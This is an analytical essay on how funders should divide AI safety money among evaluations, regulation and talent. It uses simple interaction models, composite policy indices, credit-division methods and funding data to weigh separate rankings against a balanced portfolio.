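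*GiveWell for AI safety* describes an attempt to estimate how much good an extra donation to various AI safety nonprofits would do. The author considered starting with a category such as "technical" or "governance" and narrowing it down, but this didn't seem the most natural way to divide the field. That doubt is about the categories and doesn't address interdependence.

BlueDot's point that many strategies work better together supplies part of the objection. No single author seems to have published the whole argument, so this version is a reconstruction:

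1. The effect of adding to one lever depends on how much of the others there is.
2. A separate ranking gives each lever a value without fixing those amounts.
3. The ranking can therefore recommend the wrong lever to anyone whose situation differs from the one its author had in mind.

The American testing centre is some evidence for the first premise, since it had skilled staff but apparently little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. The second premise is true of many rankings but not all, because an author can state the amounts. How often the conclusion matters in practice depends on how strongly the levers interact.

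### Three simple models

Let E, R and T be the amounts of evaluations, regulation and talent, and let V be the total value they produce together. Three formulas for V make very different assumptions:

- **Sum**, V = E + R + T. Each lever works on its own, whatever happens to the others.
- **Product**, V = E × R × T. Each lever scales the effect of the others, and if one is missing, the other two achieve nothing.
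- **Minimum**, V = min(E, R, T). The scarcest lever sets the limit, and any surplus of the others is wasted.

Two levers are complements if their cross-effect, the effect of one on the marginal value of the other, is positive. For evaluations and regulation, this means ∂²V/∂E∂R > 0. The cross-effect is always zero in the sum model, while in the product model it equals T, the amount of talent. At (E, R, T) = (6, 2, 5), one more unit of evaluations adds 10 in the product model, but it adds 15 if regulation first rises from 2 to 3. The difference is 5, which equals T. In the minimum model, a cross-effect appears only when levers tie for the lowest value. At (2, 2, 5), an extra unit of either evaluations or regulation adds nothing alone, but an extra unit of both adds 1.

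The table shows what one more unit of each lever would add from two starting points. All the numbers are invented.

| Starting point | Model | V | One more E | One more R | One more T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 5) | Sum | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 2, 5) | Product | 60 | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| (6, 2, 5) | Minimum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (6, 6, 2) | Sum | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 6, 2) | Product | 72 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
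| (6, 6, 2) | Minimum | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the product model, regulation is by far the best choice at the first starting point and ties for last at the second. The levers work the same way in both cases, but the second starts with plenty of regulation and few people to apply it.

### Whether interdependence causes the reversal

Diminishing returns alone could produce the same reversal. Suppose V = √E + √R + √T, so that the levers don't affect one another but each extra unit of a lever adds less than the one before. At (6, 2, 5), one more unit of E, R or T adds 0.20, 0.32 or 0.21 respectively, so regulation comes first. At (6, 6, 2), it adds 0.20, 0.20 or 0.32, so talent comes first. The product model gives the same order. The orders match because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, which is also a model with diminishing returns and no interaction.

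So the best lever changing as the amounts change doesn't prove that the levers depend on one another. In the product model, interdependence affects the size of the gains. With talent at 5, raising regulation from 2 to 6 triples the value of the next unit of evaluations, from 10 to 30. In the square-root model, the same increase leaves that value at 0.20. The difference matters to a funder choosing between AI evaluations and something unrelated, such as malaria prevention.

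Interdependence can also change the order in a way that diminishing returns can't. Suppose each lever does some good alone and all three do more together:

V = 3E + R + T + (E × R × T)/10

This formula is probably closer to reality than the pure product, because testing has found real flaws without any law requiring it, and incident-reporting rules can work without capability tests. It still leaves out cases where one lever weakens another, such as when companies hire away officials.

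If evaluations stay at 6 and regulation at 2, the amount of talent determines which of the two is more useful to increase. With talent at 2, one more unit of evaluations adds 3.4 and one more unit of regulation adds 2.2. With talent at 8, the gains are 4.6 and 5.8. Regulation now adds more because there are enough people to make use of it. A single ranking of evaluations against regulation would therefore be wrong in one of these cases, even if it were based on the exact levels of both.

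But the objection succeeds only if the interaction is large compared with the differences between what the levers achieve separately. If the last term were divided by 100 instead of 10, talent would have to exceed 50 before regulation overtook evaluations. At any realistic amount of talent, ranking evaluations first would then be right, even though the levers would still be complements. Nobody has measured the interaction or the differences between the levers for AI safety.

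### Indices that add up scores

Several indices of countries' AI policies use a weighted version of the sum model. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that a surplus in one area can then offset a deficit in another. The weights determine how large a surplus is needed to offset a given deficit, although readers usually take them as measures of importance.

The Global AI Index, which the media company Tortoise publishes, assigns fixed values in the way the objection describes. It measures the capacity to develop and use AI, so it doesn't rank safety measures. According to *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices (2024)*, the 2023 edition gave talent a weight of 15 percent and government strategy 4 percent. An extra point for talent was therefore worth 3.75 points for strategy, whether a country had many specialists or hardly any.

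Another index, Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index, used equally weighted averages at every level in its 2024 edition, according to *Data Critique*, a page on a University of California website. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) describe the 2025 edition's six pillars as "interrelated" and argue that good governance and secure infrastructure allow a government to support the spread of AI through the economy. An equally weighted average can't represent that kind of link.

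Schwab and colleagues averaged two of the levers in an appendix to their study of twenty jurisdictions. Their score for democracy and AI governance infrastructure is the mean of several items, including one for the status of a country's AI regulatory body and one for its AI legislation. A founding AI safety institute and a fully enforced general AI law each earn 10 points. On these two items alone, a country with such an institute but no law averages 5, as does a country with such a law but no institute, although the first would next need a law and the second an institute. The study's main findings are more useful here because they cover binding laws and evaluation bodies separately.

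The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and a much wider range of aims, including gender equality and workers' rights. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, explain that it gives 60 percent of the weight to AI policy, 30 percent to enabling conditions such as the rule of law, and 10 percent to the work of civil society. They call this kind of average "fully compensatory". For example, a country that scores 80 for policy, 40 for conditions and 0 for civil society gets the same total, 60, as a country that scores 60 on everything.

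A geometric average, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, would treat these countries differently and, in its pure form, would give the first country zero. Adeleke and colleagues tested a softened version that adds 50 to every score beforehand and subtracts 50 from the result, which would give the first country about 56. Even so, geometric averaging changed the rankings more than any other choice they tested. Their published uncertainty ranges for each country leave out this method, so the United States' range of 21st to 33rd doesn't reflect doubt about whether strengths should make up for weaknesses.

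They had a reasonable motive for adding scores instead of multiplying them. Many countries have only just begun to make AI policy and score zero on several items, so multiplying would hide almost everything they have done. The index multiplies only to penalise governments for using AI systems it classes as an unacceptable risk, which cuts a country's total by 4 percent for one system and by 10 percent for four or more. The penalty is meant to stop good scores elsewhere from fully cancelling documented misuse, but a country with a score of 60 would lose at most 6 points.

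The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators and puts each result in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D, without using totals. A country must meet specific conditions to reach a tier, so many minor achievements can't make up for an unmet essential condition. For example, a country with a binding AI law can't rise above the third tier for laws and policies unless an authority has also investigated or acted against a specific AI product.

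Sixteen of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only five had them for controlling how companies deploy AI. The method assesses each indicator separately, so it can't show whether a country's testers and regulators work together. But it does show which one is missing, which an average would have hidden.

### Dividing credit for a joint result

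People also rank levers by how much each has contributed so far. In the product model at (6, 2, 5), completely removing any one lever reduces V from 60 to 0, so each lever gets credit for 100 percent of the result and the credits sum to 300 percent. The mixed formula also assigns too much credit, but the excess is smaller. Its total at the same point is 31, and removing evaluations, regulation or talent would reduce that by 24, 8 or 11 respectively, so the credits sum to 139 percent.

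Each of those individual figures is correct, but it is a mistake to expect them to add up to the total. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a speaker who wins a debate by two judges' votes to one. The speaker and both of those judges were necessary for the win, so each of the three made all the difference.

*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), by the biologist Richard Lewontin, discusses the same problem for genes and environment. It argues that when causes interact, nobody can assign each one a share of a single outcome. If two people lay bricks, we can count the bricks each of them laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't compare the volumes of mortar and bricks to work out how much of the wall each person built.

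Lewontin mainly criticized the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the differences within a group among their causes. Its results depend on how much each cause varies in that group. Suppose a plant's height equals the quality of its seed multiplied by the amount of water it gets, and two greenhouses grow plants under every combination of the values below.

| | Seed quality | Water | Variation due to seed | Variation due to water |
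|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse A | 4 or 6 | 1 or 9 | 6% | 91% |
| Greenhouse B | 1 or 9 | 4 or 6 | 91% | 6% |

The remaining few percent come from the interaction. Plants grow by the same rule in both greenhouses, yet water seems decisive in one and almost irrelevant in the other. Comparing countries could mislead in the same way. If laws varied greatly between countries but the supply of specialists hardly varied, law would seem to explain most of the differences in safety, even if specialists were just as necessary.

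The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against the "share-of-the-total" view, which gives everyone an equal share of the credit and is one way to try to fix the double counting. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), he held that people should ask what difference an act makes compared with the alternatives. Carter's *Dilemmas* retells one of his examples, in which four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing together on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people alone elsewhere. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place. An equal share credits you with 25 lives for staying, but leaving would raise the number saved from 100 to 110.

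In another of Parfit's examples, nobody can replace you, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. If you leave to save them, the hundred die, so fifty fewer people survive. Comparing those fifty with your share of the joint rescue, which is still 25, would wrongly favour leaving. A funder of AI safety faces both situations. Paying for a regulator's new technical team achieves little if the government would have paid anyway, and a great deal if the whole enforcement effort would otherwise fail.

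The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a more careful way to divide credit. Each lever's share is the average value it adds when the levers are introduced one at a time, taken over every possible order. The shares always sum to the total value the levers add. In the product model, only the last lever introduced adds anything. Each lever comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

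| Product model at (6, 2, 5) | Evaluations | Regulation | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the lever disappears | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shapley credit, starting from none of each | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley credit, starting from one unit of each | 24.2 | 12.2 | 22.7 |
| Gain from one more unit | 10 | 30 | 12 |

The Shapley value is a poor guide to spending, though it is a sensible way to share praise or split the cost of a joint project. When the calculation starts from one unit of each lever, regulation gets the least credit because there is so little of it, and for the same reason another unit would add the most. The credits also depend on the starting point, which somebody has to choose.

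### When every step has to succeed

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 paper, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, making a product takes many tasks, and its expected value is proportional to the chances that workers do each task properly, multiplied together. A firm can't make up for one careless worker by hiring several more. Kremer concluded that firms with good workers gain the most from adding another, so highly skilled people tend to work together.

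Catching a dangerous AI model could work similarly. Suppose testers have a 90 percent chance of designing a test that can reveal the danger and a 90 percent chance of getting enough access to run it, and the regulator has a 50 percent chance of acting on the result. If these chances are independent, the process succeeds about 41 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5). Raising the regulator's chance to 60 percent adds 8.1 percentage points, while raising the testers' chance of designing a good test to 100 percent adds only 4.5.

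In a second country where all three chances are 50 percent, the same improvement in the regulator adds only 2.5 points. So the weakest step is the best one to improve within a country, but the same improvement adds more in countries where the other steps are already strong. A funder who wants to help the country with the weakest institutions may need to improve several of them before seeing much benefit.

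The model is too pessimistic if there are other ways to catch the danger. Suppose whistleblowers and incident reports independently expose 30 percent of the cases that the testing process misses. The first country then catches about 58 percent of dangerous models, and the better regulator adds 5.7 percentage points instead of 8.1. Ranking the levers separately is less misleading when there are backups, because each step is less critical.

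### Ranking from a stated starting point

A ranking by marginal value is still valid despite these objections if it states its starting point. Without one, "regulation matters most" has no clear meaning in the product model. Starting from (6, 2, 5), the next unit should go to regulation, which remains the best choice until it reaches 5 and ties with talent. This is a good answer for someone who only wants to know where to spend this year's money.

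The ranking also depends on cost, and the worked numbers are based on a unit of each lever costing the same. If a unit of regulation cost four times as much as the others, its gain of 30 would fall to 7.5 per unit of money, below the 12 for talent and the 10 for evaluations. Campaigning for a law also produces uneven gains. Half a campaign may achieve nothing, and the last vote can decide whether the bill passes, so the average gain over the whole campaign would misstate the value of the next step.

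*Making Choices in Health*, the World Health Organization's 2003 guide to cost-effectiveness analysis, recommends assessing interacting interventions both individually and in combination, because their joint costs and benefits may differ from the sum of the separate ones.

| Programme | Cost | Healthy years gained |
|---|---|---|
| Screening only | €1 million | 0 |
| Treatment only | €2 million | 200 |
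| Screening and treatment | €2.8 million | 1,000 |

Screening looks worthless when assessed alone, because finding a disease doesn't cure it. Treatment alone costs €10,000 for each healthy year gained. Once treatment exists, adding screening costs only €800,000 because the programmes share clinics. It gains 800 more healthy years, at €1,000 each. An analyst who ranked the two separately would have rejected screening, even though it was the best next step.

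Analysts could describe AI policies in the same way, for example by comparing ten more specialists at a regulator, a legal right of access to models, and both together. The number of combinations would grow quickly, since three levers at three levels each make 27. Analysts would also lack the trial results and death rates that health economists use, so their estimates of the benefits would be largely guesswork.

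A rougher check needs less data. A funder can list several plausible starting points and several guesses about how strongly the levers interact, then see which lever ranks first in each case. If the same lever nearly always ranks first, the separate ranking is good enough to act on. If the top lever keeps changing, the funder should find out how much of each lever a particular country already has before deciding.

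## What would a balanced portfolio be, and does interdependence support one?

A funder that knows how much of each lever already exists still has to decide how to divide its money. Many people recommend a balanced portfolio, but "balanced" can mean at least four things, and interdependence supports only some of them.

### Four meanings of balance

In the simplest sense, a balanced portfolio would give each lever a third of the money. Few people, if any, defend this. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) for spreading money across very different causes, but he said he didn't mean dividing it evenly.

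Economists would more often recommend equalizing marginal returns. The funder keeps giving to the lever where the next euro does the most good, until the gain there is no higher than elsewhere. The resulting shares can be very unequal. Karnofsky argued partly along these lines. He guessed that in a field such as AI risk, ten times as much money might do only twice as much good, so a very large funder should also look elsewhere.

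Balance can also mean that every lever has the minimum it needs to function. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate, seems to have this in mind. It funds AI evaluations but calls evaluation capacity "worthless" if the institutions that use it disappear. This definition leaves open how to spend the money that remains once every lever has its minimum.

Finally, a funder can diversify because it may be wrong about which lever works. Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) applied this idea to technical research and valued projects that covered reasonable assumptions nobody else was exploring. In *The Flood*, Leicht wants donors to American AI policy to build a set of "uncorrelated bets". BlueDot argues for combining strategies on grounds of both insurance and interdependence, but doesn't suggest how large each share should be.

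### Why complements can call for unequal shares

Suppose the scarcest lever sets the limit on the whole result, and the field has 40 units of evaluations, 10 of regulation and 30 of talent. A funder has 20 more units to spend.

| Spending | Evaluations | Regulation | Talent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| All on regulation | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Even split | 46.7 | 16.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 |

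Spending everything on regulation raises the result by 20, three times as much as the even split does. The next 20 units are best split equally between regulation and talent, which would bring all three levers to 40. After that, an even split across all three is best. In this model, interdependence favours balanced totals, but a funder has to spend unevenly to reach them.

Even the total amounts of evaluations, regulation and talent needn't be equal if some matter more than others. For example, the result V might be E^0.5 × R^0.3 × T^0.2, where E, R and T are the three amounts. One more unit of evaluations then adds about 0.5V/E to the result, one of regulation 0.3V/R and one of talent 0.2V/T. If a unit of each costs the same, none exists yet and the funder can buy 100 units, these gains are equal at 50 units of evaluations, 30 of regulation and 20 of talent, which gives a result of 35.7.

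An even split gives 33.3, only 7 percent less, while leaving out any lever gives zero. The formula therefore gives a strong reason to fund every lever at some minimum level, but only a weak reason to fine-tune the shares. An even split is also safer for a funder who may have the exponents wrong. If the true exponents were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the 50-30-20 division would give only 27.1, while the even split would still give 33.3. This is a reasonable argument for equal shares, but it depends on the funder's uncertainty about the exponents rather than on the levers' interdependence.

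The best shares also apply to the field's existing and new resources combined. If the field already had 60, 20 and 20 units and gained another 100, the best totals would be 100, 60 and 40, so the new money should be split 40, 40 and 20.

### How the field divides its money

Nobody seems to have published a reliable breakdown of AI safety funding across evaluations, regulation and the supply of specialists. The closest is *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field that lists $763.6 million of grants and public programmes since 2005. It classes $326.1 million (43 percent) as field-building, which includes fellowships, and $96.7 million (13 percent) as evaluations. Governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

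On these figures, talent appears to have received more than three times as much as evaluations, but the ratio depends on the classification of one large programme. Field-building includes the British government's £100 million taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute and mainly tests models. Moving that sum, about $125 million, would raise evaluations to $222 million and reduce field-building to $201 million. The evaluations category also includes $9.8 million for the EU AI Office, which is a regulator. Some amounts are budgets that governments announced but may not have spent.

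Past totals are also a poor guide to present funding because it has grown so fast. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building. The organisation expected more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. This category covers much of two levers, so the totals don't show how the money divides between them. An analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* found that 68 percent of Coefficient Giving's $28 million in recorded technical grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarking, but that sample is far too small to represent the more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

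It is easier to see who provides the money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each of 13 funders will give in 2026:

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million |
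| Seven others together | $138 million |

The total is about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient Giving provides more than half. Many of the numbers are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Trace may give a better breakdown. *Announcing Trace* describes it as a database of more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of Trace's cause labels and may have made mistakes.

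### One donor, one worker and the whole field

In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) argued that people should make all their donations to the one charity they think most worthy. If the first $100 does the most good there, so will the second, provided the gifts are small compared with the problem. In *Donation-Splitting*, Freitas-Groff (2020) accepted the general argument, although he had split his own donations that year. Donors who give to one charity each year can switch when new evidence appears, so they may still support several levers over a lifetime.

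Interdependence makes little difference to a small donor. In the model that multiplies the levers, the starting point is again 6 units of evaluations, 2 of regulation and 5 of talent. A donor with 0.02 units adds 0.6 to the product by giving everything to regulation. Splitting the gift equally between regulation and evaluations adds 0.4005, of which only 0.0005 comes from the interaction between the two halves. In the discussion of *On charities and linear utility*, one participant argued that individual donors can ignore joint effects because they so rarely face them.

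A large funder is in a different position because its own spending changes which of the three is scarcest. From the same starting point, spending 8 units on regulation alone would raise the result from 60 to 300, while spending 1 on evaluations, 5 on regulation and 2 on talent would raise it to 343.

The field can therefore be balanced even if most of its donors aren't, but somebody has to track the total spent on each area. Suppose ten funders notice the shortage of regulation in the 40-10-30 example, and each spends 20 units on it. The result rises to 30, as it would if only one of them had acted, because talent is now the limit. Public information often arrives too late to prevent this duplication. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a Coefficient Giving grantmaker explained that an organisation may look short of money only because news of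 its latest large grant hasn't spread.

Workers can rarely work on all three levers, and they differ in what they do well. Suppose Ana could produce 6 units of testing or 5 of legal work in a year, and Ben could produce 4 of testing or 1 of legal work. Ana is better at both, but if she does the legal work and Ben does the testing, they produce 5 units of legal work and 4 of testing. If they swap, they produce 1 unit of legal work and 6 of testing. Ben should probably stay in testing even if legal work is the bottleneck, because he would add so little to it. BlueDot similarly recommends that groups with different skills pursue different strategies while staying loosely coordinated.

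Small budgets are also limited by minimum viable scale, the least money or staff a project needs to work at all. If a useful testing team costs €2 million a year, a funder that divides €3 million equally among the levers can't fund one. It could instead fund only the team or pool its money with other funders. Coefficient Giving's programme for founders of new safety organisations offers between $200,000 and $2 million at the earliest stage, according to Manifund, so many projects need more than an ordinary donor can give alone.

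### What takes longest

Money can change hands in a day, but the levers take very different amounts of time to build.

| What the funder wants | Evidence | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| A new EU law in force and enforceable | The AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its enforcement powers in August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |
| A state law after a failed attempt | California, from the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53 | 1 year |
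| An experienced evaluator, starting with a newcomer | A ten-week fellowship, then the four years that were the median minimum in job adverts | More than 4 years |
| A demanding new test | The British institute's Zero Energy simulation | 5 months |

These are single cases or small samples, and four years of experience may not be enough to lead a team. An employer can get an experienced evaluator much sooner by hiring one from an AI company.

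If very advanced AI were two years away, a test whose development began today could be in use for 19 months. A new law on the EU's timetable would arrive too late, and people entering the safety field today would still be juniors. If such AI were ten years away, the law would have almost five years to work and the newcomers would have almost six years as experienced staff, but the test would probably have become too easy long before then. Shorter forecasts therefore strengthen the case for new tests, recruiting experienced staff and better enforcement of existing laws, while longer ones strengthen the case for training and new legislation.

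Coefficient Giving prepares for both short and long timelines. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others hedge across different dates. That seems reasonable, since a programme that is useful only if timelines are long still has half its full value in expectation if the chance of long timelines is 50 percent.

Funders should often pay first for the work that takes longest, provided there is enough time to finish it. A funder that wants a working system in six years might campaign for a law now, start training people within a year and pay for most of the tests near the end, so that they suit the models then in use. Its spending would look unbalanced every year, even though it was working towards a balanced result.

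Organisations also need time before they can use a large grant well. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donations and argues that money is worth more now than in two years, because grantees need time to hire and plan. Leicht similarly argues that a new advocacy group in Washington needs trusted staff and a track record before politicians will listen to it. In August 2026 EA Funds replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, whose early-stage grants are meant to help the field absorb the expected donations.

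Giving the money away also takes skilled people. According to the post on the shortage of grantmakers, which was also a recruitment appeal, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving can hire recent graduates for some of these jobs, but it too is limited by how many people its experienced managers can supervise.

### Insurance against being wrong

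The economist Harry Markowitz gave diversification its standard mathematical form in *Portfolio Selection* (1952). If two investments each have a typical swing (standard deviation) of 20 percent and their returns are unrelated, holding half of each reduces the swing to about 14 percent. If they always rise and fall together, the swing stays at 20 percent. These results don't require the investments to be complements.

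Karnofsky doubted that donors should care about such swings in the way investors do. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, but a donor can accept the risk that a grant fails in exchange for a good chance of a large success. He argued for spreading money because of diminishing returns and strong uncertainty about which cause was best. Suppose a given sum does 1 unit of good in each of nine causes and 5 units in a tenth, and giving any one cause ten times as much does only twice as much good. Putting ten such sums into the best cause does 10 units of good, while giving one to each cause does 14.

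The argument fails if one option is far better than the rest. If the tenth cause did 100 units of good, concentrating on it would do 200 units in total, while spreading the money would do 109. Karnofsky was also comparing causes as different as farm animal welfare and AI risk, so applying his reasoning to evaluations, regulation and the supply of specialists within AI safety extends it beyond that comparison. His point about option value still applies well, because a funder that already has staff and contacts in several areas can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind.

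Interdependence can weaken the insurance. Suppose each lever has an independent 80 percent chance of working. If any one would be enough to prevent a disaster, funding all three gives a 99 percent chance of success. If all three have to work, the chance is only 51 percent. The funder still needs to support all three in the second case, but none of them protects against the failure of another. BlueDot's two reasons for combining strategies therefore conflict, because the more strictly the levers depend on one another, the less insurance a mixture provides.

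A funder can get more protection by diversifying within each lever. It could support two testing methods that fail for different reasons, or both fellowships and the recruitment of experienced professionals. Leicht, for example, proposes separate groups that can explain AI safety to Republicans, Democrats and others in terms each will accept, so that the whole cause doesn't fail if one political strategy does.

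### When every lever relies on the same money

Spreading grants across evaluations, regulation and the supply of specialists gives little security if the money all comes from the same funder. Suppose each funder has a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in a given period, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that every lever loses its funding | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
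| One funder pays for all three | 10% | 10% |
| A different funder pays for each | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two funders back each lever, and either could sustain it | 0.0001% | 3% |

Having a different funder for each lever makes it very unlikely that all three will fail, but more likely that at least one will. If all three levers are necessary, this is worse than having a single funder. Two funders for each lever would be much safer, if the funders are independent.

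Many of the present funders aren't independent of one another. Coefficient Giving relies mainly on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provides $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is a backer of Lightcone Commons, another fund on Manifund's list. Coefficient Giving advises dozens of other funders, which helps them coordinate but could spread the same mistake among them. Leicht's *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* describes how the American AI safety policy movement began with similarly few donors and few routes for training people.

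The field has already lost a major funder suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pledged about $160 million when it launched. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that the fund had paid out $18.7 million in named AI safety grants before the exchange collapsed in November 2022, and some recipients had to return money.

AI companies are another shared point of failure. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder on the list, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Leicht expects a large increase in donations from employees of AI companies that are about to go public. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for evaluations, also gets money from leading developers and philanthropic partners, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A fall in AI share prices could therefore cut funding for testers, policy groups and fellowships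 at the same time. AI companies also control most of the testers' access to models.

Some funders try to limit this dependence. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI businesses, but by default donates its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the effects of its policy grants. Public money is less exposed to share prices, though it depends on politics.

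### The case for putting the money into law

Some people would reject a balanced portfolio and spend most of the new money on winning legislation. The Counterfactual, a blog on AI safety strategy, argues that without a law, companies can ignore every technical advance in safety. It adds that the research field is too small to absorb billions of dollars, whereas political campaigns and the media already have ways to spend such sums. Most Americans say they favour safety rules, but voters in a spring 2026 poll ranked AI near the bottom of 30 issues. The AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, one of the groups on the other side, spent $310,000.

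Interdependence strengthens this argument. A good law could give evaluators access, create jobs for specialists and make taxpayers or companies pay for both. A donor who funded testing directly might then be paying for something the law would later provide. Legislation can also take the longest, so there is reason to start with it. If the lack of a good law is what most limits progress, funding evaluations and the training of specialists for the sake of balance would delay all three.

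Leicht replies that political money soon stops buying much. Once a group has a convincing message and a few committed politicians, further spending mostly goes into expensive election contests, where it attracts opponents. He cites Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who supported AI safety and lost a New York primary in 2026 despite $19 million of spending, by Leicht's estimate. The defeat suggests that $1 billion wouldn't buy fifty times as much influence as $20 million, though one loss doesn't show that campaigns are useless.

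A law also needs some testers and officials on the day it takes effect, and new ones take years to train. The Counterfactual partly accepts this, since it would use some of the money to recruit senior researchers, train grantmakers and help fellows find permanent jobs. Its plan therefore heavily favours law but gives the other levers some support, which is compatible with a working minimum for each.

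The right split depends on the jurisdiction. In the United States, where the federal testing centre still lacks authority, a large share for legislation is easy to defend. In the EU, which already has the law, additional funding would probably do more good if spent on people and tests to enforce it.
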